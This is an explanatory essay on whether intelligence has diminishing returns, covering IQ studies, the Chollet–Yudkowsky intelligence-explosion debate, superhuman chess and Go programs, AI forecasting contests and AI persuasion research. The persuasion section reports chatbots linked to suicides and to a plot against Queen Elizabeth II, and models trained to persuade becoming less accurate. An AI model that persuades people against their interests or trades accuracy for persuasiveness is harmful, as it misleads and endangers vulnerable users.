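An intelligence test combines several kinds of task, such as completing patterns, defining words and doing arithmetic. People who do well on one kind tend to do well on the others. The psychologist Richard Haier said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a single common factor, known as g, usually accounts for around half the variation in results on a varied set of tests.

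An IQ test's publisher compares a person's answers with those of a large sample and assigns scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. Someone with an IQ of 115 did better than about 84 per cent of people, someone with 130 better than about 98 per cent, and someone with 145 better than all but one in 740. An IQ is therefore a rank, and it doesn't measure how much better one person reasons than another. If everyone became twice as good at reasoning, the average IQ would still be 100.

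On the Finnish army's nine-band test, which supplied the investors' scores, the average band can fall while ability rises. The average is meant to be 5. Terviö (2023) reports in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* that it gradually rose from 5.05 among men born in 1962 to 5.87, because conscripts were improving and the army had kept the boundaries between bands fixed. In 1996 the army apparently redrew the boundaries, and the average fell to 5.17 in a single year, although conscripts were still answering more questions correctly than before.

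Nobody can say, then, whether a person with an IQ of 150 reasons 10 per cent better than average or ten times better. But we can ask whether people who rank higher achieve more, and whether this still holds among the highest scorers.

### Chollet's argument from circumstances

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that the gains from higher intelligence do not continue very far. He thought that what a mind can do depends on its body, upbringing, tools and surroundings. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read, and would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words. Chollet believed that circumstances still limit people more than their brains do, and that most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in books, computers and institutions. He wrote that if the brain mattered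 most, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional control over their surroundings and would solve the great outstanding problems, but that in practice they don't. He expected an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, to achieve about as much as a clever person.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He disputed the claim about geniuses by quoting Scott Aaronson, who had responded by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. But Yudkowsky's main objection was that we can learn little about AI from human geniuses, because human brains are so alike. Einstein's brain, for example, was not a hundred times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's.

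Einstein could not have had a complicated new mental organ. Suppose such an organ needed ten genetic parts, each carried by half the population. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the parts. Complicated machinery therefore either spreads to nearly everyone or never forms, and people differ only in details, like cars of the same model. Yudkowsky concluded that the achievements of the cleverest people do not limit what an AI could do, just as the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket did not limit what people could do.

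The objection works, but it also weakens his use of Newton and Einstein. The range of human ability is too small to show either that returns run out or how large they become far above that range. Chollet's claim has a different flaw, which is that he wanted to see "proportionally exceptional" attainment, but attainment can't be proportional to a rank. His other claim, that high-IQ people achieve little, is easier to check.

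### Differences within the top 1 per cent

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, begun in 1971, was designed to follow more than 5,000 talented Americans for 50 years. Most of them entered through talent searches that gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a university admissions test meant for students about four years older. As *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* explains, the harder test could tell exceptional children apart, because many of them would have got nearly everything right on a test for their own age.

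Robertson, Smeets and colleagues (2010) reviewed the later achievements of people in the top 1 per cent for mathematical reasoning. Even within this group, those who scored higher at 13 had achieved more in education, work and creative fields decades later. Overall ability predicted how much they achieved, and the balance between their mathematical, verbal and spatial abilities predicted the field they achieved it in.

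The top 1 per cent covers a wide range of ability. It starts at an IQ of about 135, its upper quarter at 142, and the top one in 10,000 people at 156. This helps explain why published figures for the success of gifted children differ so much. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* gives rates of doctorates, publications, patents and university tenure two to eight times those of the general population. *Sustained Attention in Intellectually Gifted Children Assessed Using a Continuous Performance Test* cites a study of only the top one in 10,000, in which the rate of doctorates was 50 times the general one. If about 1 per cent of people earn a doctorate, 50 times that rate is half the group. The rate could at most double again, so doctorates are a poor measure of further benefits above that level.

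The writer Erik Hoel has objected that these researchers also helped the talented children they were studying. In one of the studies, 95 per cent of participants had skipped grades, taken university courses early or sped up their schooling in some other way. The extra help may account for part of the gap between the participants and everyone else. It is less likely to explain differences among the participants, since almost all of them received it, unless the highest scorers received much more.

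### Whether the benefits level off

Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, found no threshold above which IQ stops mattering, though many people believe there is one at about 120. They also found no sign that high ability does harm, which counts against Chollet's suggestion that very high IQ comes with more mental illness. They used data on 48,558 people from four long-running studies in the United States and Britain, and checked whether a curve fitted the data better than a straight line for each outcome in education, work, health and social life. Depending on the outcome, the straight line explained between 0.2 and 25.6 per cent of the variation on average, and allowing it to bend explained only about another 0.1 per cent.

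The highest of those figures, 25.6 per cent, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. A person two standard deviations above average in ability would then be, on average, one standard deviation above average in the outcome. But the outcomes of people with identical ability would still vary 86 per cent as much as those of people in general, because most of the variation comes from things other than ability.

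Studies of job performance have found similar results. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* reports that an earlier analysis of many studies found a curved relation between ability and job performance in only 5 to 6 per cent of them, about as many as chance alone would produce at the usual standard of significance. These findings don't establish what happens at the extreme. A representative sample of 48,558 people contains only about 65 with an IQ above 145, so a plateau starting there would hardly affect the results.

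Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the cognitive test scores of Swedish conscripts with their pay at ages 35 to 45. The study covered 59,387 men, who took the test at 18 or 19 (Fortune, 2023). Average ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at around one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. Ability had a similar but weaker relationship with occupational prestige. Among professions such as doctors, professors, judges and members of parliament, differences in prestige were unrelated to ability (Linköping University, 2023).

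*Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) found no such plateau in neighbouring Finland and Norway, using data on more than 350,000 men in each country. The top 1 per cent of earners scored on average one standard deviation above median earners, who scored about half a standard deviation above the bottom 1 per cent. Ability rose fastest with pay at the very top. In Terviö's earlier Finnish data, 29 per cent of the top earners were in the highest ability band, which should hold about 4 per cent of men.

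### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement arises because the Swedish researchers asked how able the highest earners are, whereas Brown and colleagues asked how well the most able people do. These questions can have different answers. Imagine 10,000 men, 1,000 of them very able. Of the able men, 20 per cent get well-paid jobs, compared with 5 per cent of the rest, so the well-paid group consists of 200 able men and 450 others. Suppose a tenth of this group, 20 able men and 45 others, then get enormous salaries by pure luck. Able men make up 31 per cent of both the well-paid group and the new top group, so ability has stopped rising with pay, but an able man is still four times as likely as any other man to get an enormous salary.

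Keuschnigg and colleagues suspected that luck and family background decide who gets the very highest salaries in Sweden. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* cites Denrell and Liu (2012) on why the most extreme successes can be a sign of luck instead of skill.

The Swedish and Finnish results still conflict, although researchers asked the same question in both countries. The dip among the top 1 per cent of Swedish earners is based on only about 590 men, but the plateau covers roughly the top tenth, nearly 6,000 men, and is unlikely to be chance. Terviö called the difference a mystery. The two countries may distinguish wages from investment income differently, which would matter mostly for the rich, although leaving out business owners' income made little difference in Finland. Sweden also tested men before military service began, including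 many who never served. If some future high earners did not try hard on the test, their scores would understate their ability. Terviö thought this plausible but had no direct evidence.

This plateau probably does not come from a ceiling on the test, which can create a false plateau by giving the same score to the very able and the extraordinary. The highest Swedish band should begin about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, well above the level at which average ability stopped rising. The Finnish army uses the same kind of scale, and Terviö got almost the same curve from the nine bands as from more detailed scores. But nine bands cannot separate people within the top 1 per cent, as the early SAT was meant to do.

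Looking only at a select group also hides the effect of ability. Suppose ability and success have a correlation of 0.5 in the whole population. Among the ablest tenth the correlation falls to about 0.23, and among the ablest hundredth to about 0.18, even though an extra point of ability adds as much to expected success as it does in the whole population. The correlation falls because members of the group are more alike in ability, so other causes account for more of the differences in their success. Professors and judges have all passed through years of selective education, so it would be surprising if ability explained much of the difference in their prestige.

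Pay is also a poor measure of what someone contributes. A lawyer can earn a fortune by winning money that the other side loses, while a scientist on a fixed salary may save thousands of lives. Patents are closer to what AI forecasters want to know about, and ability seems to make more difference to patents than to pay. Terviö cites Finnish research which found that about 7 per cent of the men with the highest score on the army's pattern test became inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of those below the median.

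Even this does not isolate the returns to intelligence, because more intelligent people also tend to have other useful traits. In Terviö's data, intelligence test scores had a correlation of 0.41 with scores on a personality test covering traits such as self-confidence. *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability* (Lindqvist and Vestman, 2009) found that a psychologist's interview predicted Swedish men's success at work better than the intelligence test did. A more intelligent machine would not necessarily have more of whatever traits the psychologists noticed.

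### Great scientists and ordinary rulers

The extreme cases seem to support both sides of the debate. A few scientists have done a very large share of the good science has done. *Improving Gifted Talent Development* cites a tally crediting about 100 people, including the discoverers of penicillin and the measles vaccine, with saving more than 5.5 billion lives. If such people are only somewhat more intelligent than their colleagues, a little extra intelligence appears to be worth a great deal.

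The tally exaggerates this by crediting the whole benefit to whoever came first. Suppose a vaccine saves a million lives a year for 50 years, and a rival would have developed it two years later. The tally credits the vaccine's inventor with 50 million lives, but only two million more people would have died without her.

Large differences in output can also come from modest differences in several abilities at once. The physicist William Shockley proposed in 1957 that publishing a paper requires a researcher to do perhaps eight things well, such as choosing a problem, recognising a result and knowing when to stop. Someone who is 50 per cent better than a colleague at each would produce about 26 times as many papers (1.5⁸). The returns to intelligence would therefore depend on how many of these abilities it improves. A 50 per cent improvement in only two would slightly more than double output.

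John von Neumann is probably the best case for large returns. He did important work on the mathematics of quantum mechanics, game theory, the atomic bomb and the design of computers. Success in so many fields is hard to attribute to luck, and colleagues who were among the best scientists alive found him far quicker than they were. Hans Bethe, a Nobel prize-winning physicist, wondered whether a brain like his indicated a species superior to man. But we remember von Neumann because he was the most striking of billions of people, and he gets some credit that belongs to others. His famous 1945 report on computer design carried only his name, although J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly had worked on the design too. His career makes it likely that a small biological difference can produce a very large difference in intellectual work, but we can't tell from it how large the difference in intelligence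 was.

Von Neumann's influence on governments was more limited. The United States sped up its work on long-range missiles after a committee he led urged it to in 1954, but it did not act on his view that it should attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets could build up their nuclear forces.

National leaders would seldom be geniuses even if intelligence greatly helped people reach office, because people with an IQ above 145 are so rare. If they were ten times as likely as anyone else to lead a country, they would still account for only about three of the world's roughly 200 leaders. Many of them may also prefer mathematics to politics. Sceptics point out that few leaders are geniuses, but even if this is right, which is hard to check because few leaders have published test scores, it is weak evidence that intelligence doesn't help. Outside national leadership, *Systematic Literature Review*,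 which covers research on gifted adults, found that they were more likely than other workers to be managers.

In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman selected about 1,500 Californian children with very high IQs. None of them won a Nobel prize, but two boys who had scored too low for the study, one of them William Shockley, later did. Critics often cite this as proof that IQ is a poor guide to genius. Warne and colleagues (2019) argued in *Low Base Rates Prevented Terman from Identifying Future Nobelists* that the prize is too rare for Terman's sample to test this. Even if each child had a one in 10,000 chance of winning, far higher than in the general population, the chance of at least one winner among the 1,500 would have been only 14 per cent.

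The sceptics' case is stronger for high office than for science in one respect. A country has one president however clever the candidates are, so greater intelligence can change who wins without creating more winners. If all the rivals become more intelligent, their gains may cancel out, as with the traders who share a forecast. The absence of geniuses from high office is therefore weak evidence about the returns to intelligence in general, and slightly better evidence about the returns in politics, where a candidate also needs other people's votes or loyalty.

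### Kasparov against the World

Exceptional intelligence would matter less if enough ordinary minds could together do the work of one exceptional mind. In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose each move by vote. Four strong young players advised them, and many discussed the position on an online forum. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky cites the game as evidence that people combine their abilities very inefficiently. He thinks a group that can share ideas only through speech and writing benefits little from having thousands of times more brain tissue than one person has.

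The crowd lost, but it played far better than its average member, who alone would have lost to Kasparov quickly. Kasparov also had an advantage because he could read the crowd's public discussions. Less thinking went into the crowd's moves than the number of players suggests, because a few strong players did much of the analysis. One game is too little to measure how close a group can come to the level of its strongest opponent.

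Voting may have been the larger handicap. Suppose 1,001 people vote independently between a good move and a tempting bad one. If each has a 55 per cent chance of choosing correctly, the majority will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but if each has a 45 per cent chance, it will be wrong just as often. A world champion's advantage lies largely in positions where most players prefer the wrong move, and adding more voters doesn't help in those positions.

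A group does much better if it can recognise a good idea once somebody has it. If each of 5,000 people has one chance in a thousand of finding the right move, the chance that at least one of them does is 99.3 per cent, and the group then needs only a reliable way to check. Volunteers could factor RSA-129 together because the work divided into separate pieces and the answer was easy to check. On such problems, a large group can make up for the lack of a brilliant member, but not if the idea is beyond everyone in the group or the others cannot tell it from a bad one.

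### Minds outside the human range

A good straight-line fit between ability and achievement among people is very weak evidence of what far more able minds would achieve. Suppose ability could be measured on an absolute scale and everyone fell within 10 per cent of the average. The table shows three possible relations between ability x and achievement, each setting the average person's achievement at 1.

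| Ability | Returns level off: 2 − e^(1−x) | Constant returns: x | Returns accelerate: e^(x−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.895 | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| 1.1 | 1.095 | 1.100 | 1.105 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 2 | 2.72 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 10 | 8,103 |

Within the human range, the three curves never differ from the straight line by more than 0.6 per cent. No study of careers could tell the curves apart, given how much luck and personality affect the results. But at ten times the average, one curve gives an achievement of 2 and another more than 8,000.

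Human data are better evidence about what happens close to the human level. Most studies find that higher ability still helps near the top, and the precocious children continued to benefit from it well into the top 1 per cent. If intelligence stopped being useful just above the best human minds, its benefits would probably shrink among the ablest people, at least in science and invention. Chollet's 2026 claim that intelligence has an upper bound is a separate one. He was right that a great deal depends on circumstances, but intelligence could still greatly benefit someone whose circumstances allow them to use it.

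An IQ test of patterns and vocabulary predicts how well people will do at unrelated jobs because people who are good at some tasks tend to be good at others. This need not be true of an AI, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns against inferring that a system has broad abilities from an excellent IQ score.

Machines may also differ from people in ways that people do not differ from one another, such as speed. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but still had to wait for their computers, progress might be 50 times faster. That would require unavoidable waiting to make up only about 2 per cent of the original working time. At 10 per cent, progress would be less than ten times faster, however quickly the researchers thought. Comparing von Neumann with his colleagues cannot show which figure is closer, because even he did not think a thousand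 times faster than they did.

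## Machines beyond human level in games, forecasting and persuasion

People differ too little in ability for their careers to show what a far more able mind would achieve. But machines have already passed the best people in a few fields, which allows a direct test of headroom, the distance between present performance on a task and the best possible. If machines pull far ahead soon after passing the human level, people were nowhere near the limit. If they stop just above it, people may have been close to the limit, or the machines may have met some other obstacle.

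### Ratings in chess and Go

Chess players measure their strength with a system that the physicist Arpad Elo designed. Players gain points when they do better than their ratings predicted and lose points when they do worse. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players each expect 0.5, and every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

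The usual rules of Go prevent draws, so a player's expected score is its chance of winning. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports ratings of 5,185 for DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero and 4,858 for an earlier version, AlphaGo Master. With that 327-point gap, AlphaGo Zero should win 1/(1 + 10^(−327/400)), or 87 per cent, of games between the two. It won 89 out of 100.

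| Player | Game | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Magnus Carlsen at his peak (2014) | Chess | 2,882 |
| Stockfish, a free program | Chess | about 3,650 |
| Best human players | Go | a little over 3,800 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | 5,185 |

Chess ratings cannot be compared with Go ratings. Even within one game, comparisons between programs and people are rough, because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs. Taken at face value, the ratings imply that Stockfish would score nearly 99 per cent against Carlsen at his best, and that the best human Go players would beat AlphaGo Zero about once in 2,000 games. People had studied both games for centuries, some of them full time, and still had much room to improve.

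### What more computing power adds

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, estimated that chess programs had improved by about 50 rating points a year for four decades. Her estimates of how much of this came from faster computers were very noisy, but consistent with about half. Half is 25 points a year, or about 38 points per doubling if computers doubled in speed every 18 months. A gain of 38 points raises a program's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50 to 55 per cent. At the same rate, the gap between Carlsen and Stockfish is equivalent to about 20 doublings, or a million times more computing.

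This return looks poor when measured in rating points, but less so when measured in odds of winning. Each doubling of computing power adds 38 points, so ratings rise only with the logarithm of computing power. But each 38-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.24, so a thousand times more computing power multiplies them by about nine.

More computing improves a game-playing program only until it plays perfectly. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained programs to play the game Hex on boards of different sizes. Their ratings rose by roughly 500 points for every tenfold increase in computing, and on small boards the ratings levelled off once the programs played perfectly.

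Chess is too large for anyone to have solved it, but most experts think that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Frequent draws compress the ratings of the strongest players. In 2018, DeepMind reported a 1,000-game match in which its program AlphaZero beat Stockfish 155 times, lost 6 games and drew 839. Its score of 57 per cent corresponds to a lead of only 52 rating points. If a program lost 2 per cent of its games to a perfect opponent and drew the rest, the perfect player would score 51 per cent and be rated only 7 points higher. Organisers of computer tournaments often start games from unbalanced positions, because the best programs would otherwise draw nearly all of them.

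Further improvement in chess programs barely changes their results against people, because the programs already score close to the maximum. Another 400 rating points would raise Stockfish's expected score against Magnus Carlsen from 98.8 to 99.9 per cent. The extra ability shows up only if the task becomes harder. For example, versions of Leela, another chess program, have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without one of their knights.

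### Chollet's ball and the claim that chess is unusual

Chess and Go could be exceptions. In March 2026 posts quoted in the economist Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion, Chollet argued that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound, and that people wrongly imagine it as a quantity like height that can grow without limit. He compared improving it to "making the ball rounder", which soon stops making much difference. He accepted that individual people fall a little short of the bound, and that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but he thought people could get most of these from external tools.

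Roundness has a maximum. One way to measure it is to divide the surface area of a ball by that of a solid with the same volume. A perfect ball scores 1 and a cube 0.81, so smoothing a cube can improve its score by at most 24 per cent. A twenty-sided die scores 0.94 and can improve by less than 7 per cent. Chollet's posts include no measurement that would show whether the human mind is more like the cube or the die. Even if people were close to the bound, two equally efficient minds could achieve very different things if one had learned from a thousand times as much experience.

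In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a claim that is easier to test. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, either at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think machines dominate chess because people calculate slowly, and that speed doesn't matter in most other work. They expect AI to far surpass people at few real tasks. On many others, they argue, chance makes much of the error unavoidable, and people already perform almost as well as possible.

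### Is it only speed?

The history of chess programs only partly supports the explanation from speed. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 a second and was far stronger, because it was much better at judging which positions were worth examining. *Measuring Hardware Overhang* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that modern software would have beaten the world champion on an ordinary desktop computer in 1994. If so, computers were already fast enough before Deep Blue won, but programmers still had to find better methods.

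A chess program can play very well without searching through possible future moves. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on ten million games that Stockfish had analysed. The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Search matters more in Go. Without it, AlphaGo Zero's rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, well below the best human players.

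Speed also matters in training. AlphaGo Zero learned from 29 million games against itself in 40 days, and a person playing ten games a day would need about 8,000 years to play that many. A fast learner can therefore have a large advantage in any task that rewards practice and gives clear results quickly, even if the task doesn't require quick calculation. Games and mathematical proofs meet these conditions, unlike elections.

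*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, cites protein folding, where accuracy had stuck at about 40 per cent before AlphaFold reached about 90. The earlier methods also ran on computers, so faster calculation cannot explain the difference. The reply also gives examples of chess experts underestimating machines. David Levy, a chess master who had won a bet against AI researchers in 1978, predicted in 1996 that Kasparov would beat Deep Blue by six games to nil. Kasparov won that match 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later. Kasparov then argued for two decades that a person working with a program would beat the program alone, but according to the reply, the person no longer added anything by about 2013.

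Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a chess player can hardly do better than defer to the machine. This fits poorly with their broader position that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who have its help. A player who copies Stockfish's moves will win because of Stockfish's ability.

### Irreducible error

Their argument about forecasting does not depend on speed. Irreducible error is the error that remains for any predictor, however intelligent, because the available information does not settle the outcome. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. If the evidence supports a probability p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

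p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

A forecaster can reduce only the second part. Suppose the evidence gives a candidate a 70 per cent chance of winning. A perfect reasoner says 70 per cent and has an expected score of 0.21. The expected score is 0.22 for someone who says 60 per cent, and 0.25 for someone who knows nothing and says 50 per cent. The perfect reasoner's lead is so small that it would take many such questions to show that she is better.

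The irreducible part of the error depends on the evidence available, so better information can lower it. A forecaster who finds an unpublished poll may move from 70 to 90 per cent, where the irreducible part is only 0.09. Intelligence can therefore help indirectly, by helping a forecaster work out where to look.

In chaotic systems, even much better evidence helps forecasts only a little, because small initial errors grow exponentially. If errors double every d days and a forecast becomes useless when they reach L times their starting size, the forecast stays useful for d × log₂(L) days. For example, if a weather forecast's errors double every 1.5 days and it becomes useless once they have grown a hundredfold, it stays useful for 1.5 × log₂(100), or about 10 days.

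| Precision of the first measurements | Useful length of the forecast |
|---|---|
| Present level | 10 days |
| 10 times better | 15 days |
| 1,000 times better | 25 days |
| 1,000,000 times better | 40 days |

A million times more precision makes the forecast only four times as long. The gain is even smaller in the real atmosphere, because very small disturbances grow faster than large ones. Weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

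Human history may be similar. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. No analyst in 1880 could have worked that out from the evidence.

But Sotala (2016) pointed out in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that a limit can exist without people having reached it. In a forecasting tournament that began in 2011, a small group of volunteers did so well that the organisers called them superforecasters. On a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2, where guessing earns 0.5, they averaged 0.25 in the first year, while the other volunteers averaged 0.37. A later study of the tournament found that superforecasters could distinguish what would happen from what would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters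 could 60 days ahead. Some of the ordinary forecasters' error was therefore reducible.

An agent can also succeed without a forecast. A good pinball player cannot predict where the ball will be in a minute, but she can hit it each time it comes down. People deal with unpredictable weather by building roofs. Chaos therefore limits an agent that must decide everything in advance much more than one that can watch and respond.

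### Forecasting contests

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction seemed likely to hold when they made it. The forecasting website Metaculus runs contests between AI systems (bots) and a team of its best human forecasters (Pros). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question relative to the Pros. The scores are logarithmic, so on a yes-or-no question, −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 per cent lower than the Pros did.

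| Contest | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

By summer 2026, the Pros' lead over the bots had almost disappeared and was far too small to distinguish from luck. A year earlier, it had been large and statistically significant. The Pros were still better individually, since four of the ten beat every bot.

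ForecastBench, a continuous test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a similar result. In October 2025 the institute reported an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, on a scale where lower is better and guessing earns 0.25. The following July, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, it reported that systems from the start-up Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system, which ranked highest, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41 per cent of the time. The results therefore don't show a difference in accuracy, but they don't establish that there is none.

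The test has two kinds of question. Programs generate the first kind from statistical series such as share prices, and AI systems had caught up with the superforecasters on these by May 2026. The second kind comes from prediction markets and similar sites, and often concerns one-off events that require more judgement. Cassi's system was the first named entrant to rank above the superforecasters on this second kind as well.

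Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The institute last collected human forecasts in July 2024, so it has to estimate how those forecasters would do on today's questions. They worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams. The institute acknowledges that its estimate grows less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The Metaculus contests do not need such an estimate, because the Pros answer the same questions as the bots at the same time.

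Good Judgment's other complaint is that the bots may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants the current price for many questions, and the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked all 527 forecasters on the site as of August. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price they had been shown, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Parity between those two is hard to interpret. If the price already reflects nearly everything anyone could know, both have reached the limit. But a system that mostly copies the crowd would also level off at about the crowd's accuracy, even if much better forecasts were possible.

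The first outright victory came on 5 September 2026, when a bot won the seasonal Metaculus Cup against hundreds of entrants. Other bots came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas, built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Luck plays some part in a single season's result, the questions covered only four months, and the Hindustan Times notes that the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

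### Where the bots' advantage comes from

The cup favours whoever is closest to the truth for longest, which suits a program that can check every question every day. One start-up's bot read election results in Amharic from official Ethiopian documents and followed Vatican newsletters to track the Pope's travels. The forecaster who describes this in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), and who works with that company, thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, but that judgement matters less than he used to believe. People rely on it because careful research takes them too long. A bot can do a week of his research in half an hour and base nearly every part of its forecast on historical frequencies.

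On this account, the recent gains come mostly from speed and volume. Better reasoning must have contributed too, since earlier models could also read quickly and were still well behind in 2025. Nobody has measured the two effects separately, but an experiment could do so by giving people and bots the same evidence and not letting them search for more. If the bots lost their advantage, that would mean it had come from research.

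Machine forecasts are also cheaper and faster than human ones. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one start-up charges a few dollars for a machine forecast that takes ten minutes. Even if machines were only as accurate as the experts, people could ask them for forecasts on thousands of decisions that nobody would have paid experts to consider.

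Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not *meaningfully outperform* trained people has held so far, since the best comparisons show a tie. They admitted that it was unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as poor calibration, so a narrow AI lead might not refute them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* was premature in saying that events were already falsifying the prediction. But the bots' accuracy rose steeply until it reached the human level, and one season without a clear gain since then is not enough to show that it has stopped rising.

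A more specific problem with the claim that people are near the limit is that forecasters, both human and artificial, have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cites a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year. Some experts think the repeated errors are a single run of bad luck, because AI's abilities tend to advance together. But if forecasters keep erring in the same direction, they could become more accurate by correcting for it.

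The contests also leave out the questions that matter most for decisions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in 2025 on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a market crash, the systems did much worse than on ordinary questions. Researchers are now testing causal forecasts with a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. Forecasts over decades are even harder to check, and the irreducible part of their error is probably larger.

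### Persuasion

There has been more room to improve on human performance in persuasion than in forecasting. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), ordinary members of the public debated either each other or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in most of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

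Neither result strictly contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which covers only persuading people to act against their own interests. They had criticised an earlier study, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, for asking participants to donate a £20 bonus to charity. They argued that people often give to charity willingly, so the test is weak evidence of whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. The same objection applies to the canvassing result. But professional canvassers have strong reasons to be good at raising money, so if a machine can nearly triple what they achieve, human performance on that task was not close to the limit.

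The evidence on persuading people to do things that harm themselves is much weaker. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites suicides linked to chatbot conversations and the case of a man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II after talking to a chatbot. These cases suggest that chatbots can contribute to terrible decisions by vulnerable people, but they do not show that AI does this better than a person could. No ethical experiment could test that directly.

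*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), an earlier study, suggests that language models are persuasive largely because they can produce many facts and claims quickly. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues in experiments with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and telling it which strategy to use did so by up to 27 per cent. Both mattered more than making the model larger or tailoring arguments to the listener. They worked largely by getting the model to produce more facts and claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Models may have an advantage over human canvassers partly because canvassers cannot recall dozens of relevant statistics in a few minutes and, if honest, will not invent them.

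This suggests that general intelligence currently brings only a modest return in persuasion, even though some other advantages bring a large one. That could change if models learned to plan over weeks of conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor also list limited human patience among the minor failings that make their prediction hard to state exactly, and machines don't have that limit.

### Noah Smith's other advantages

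Smith observes that AI has solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, yet daily life and employment have changed little. He thinks Chollet may be right that individual intelligence has diminishing returns, but gives three reasons why machines could transform the economy anyway.

The simplest advantage of artificial workers is that people can copy them. The supply of human minds depends on the birth rate, which is falling, whereas a company can add artificial workers by building data centres. Smith compares this to discovering how to manufacture land in any city. Adding these workers would make each person more productive even if no machine were smarter than its owner.

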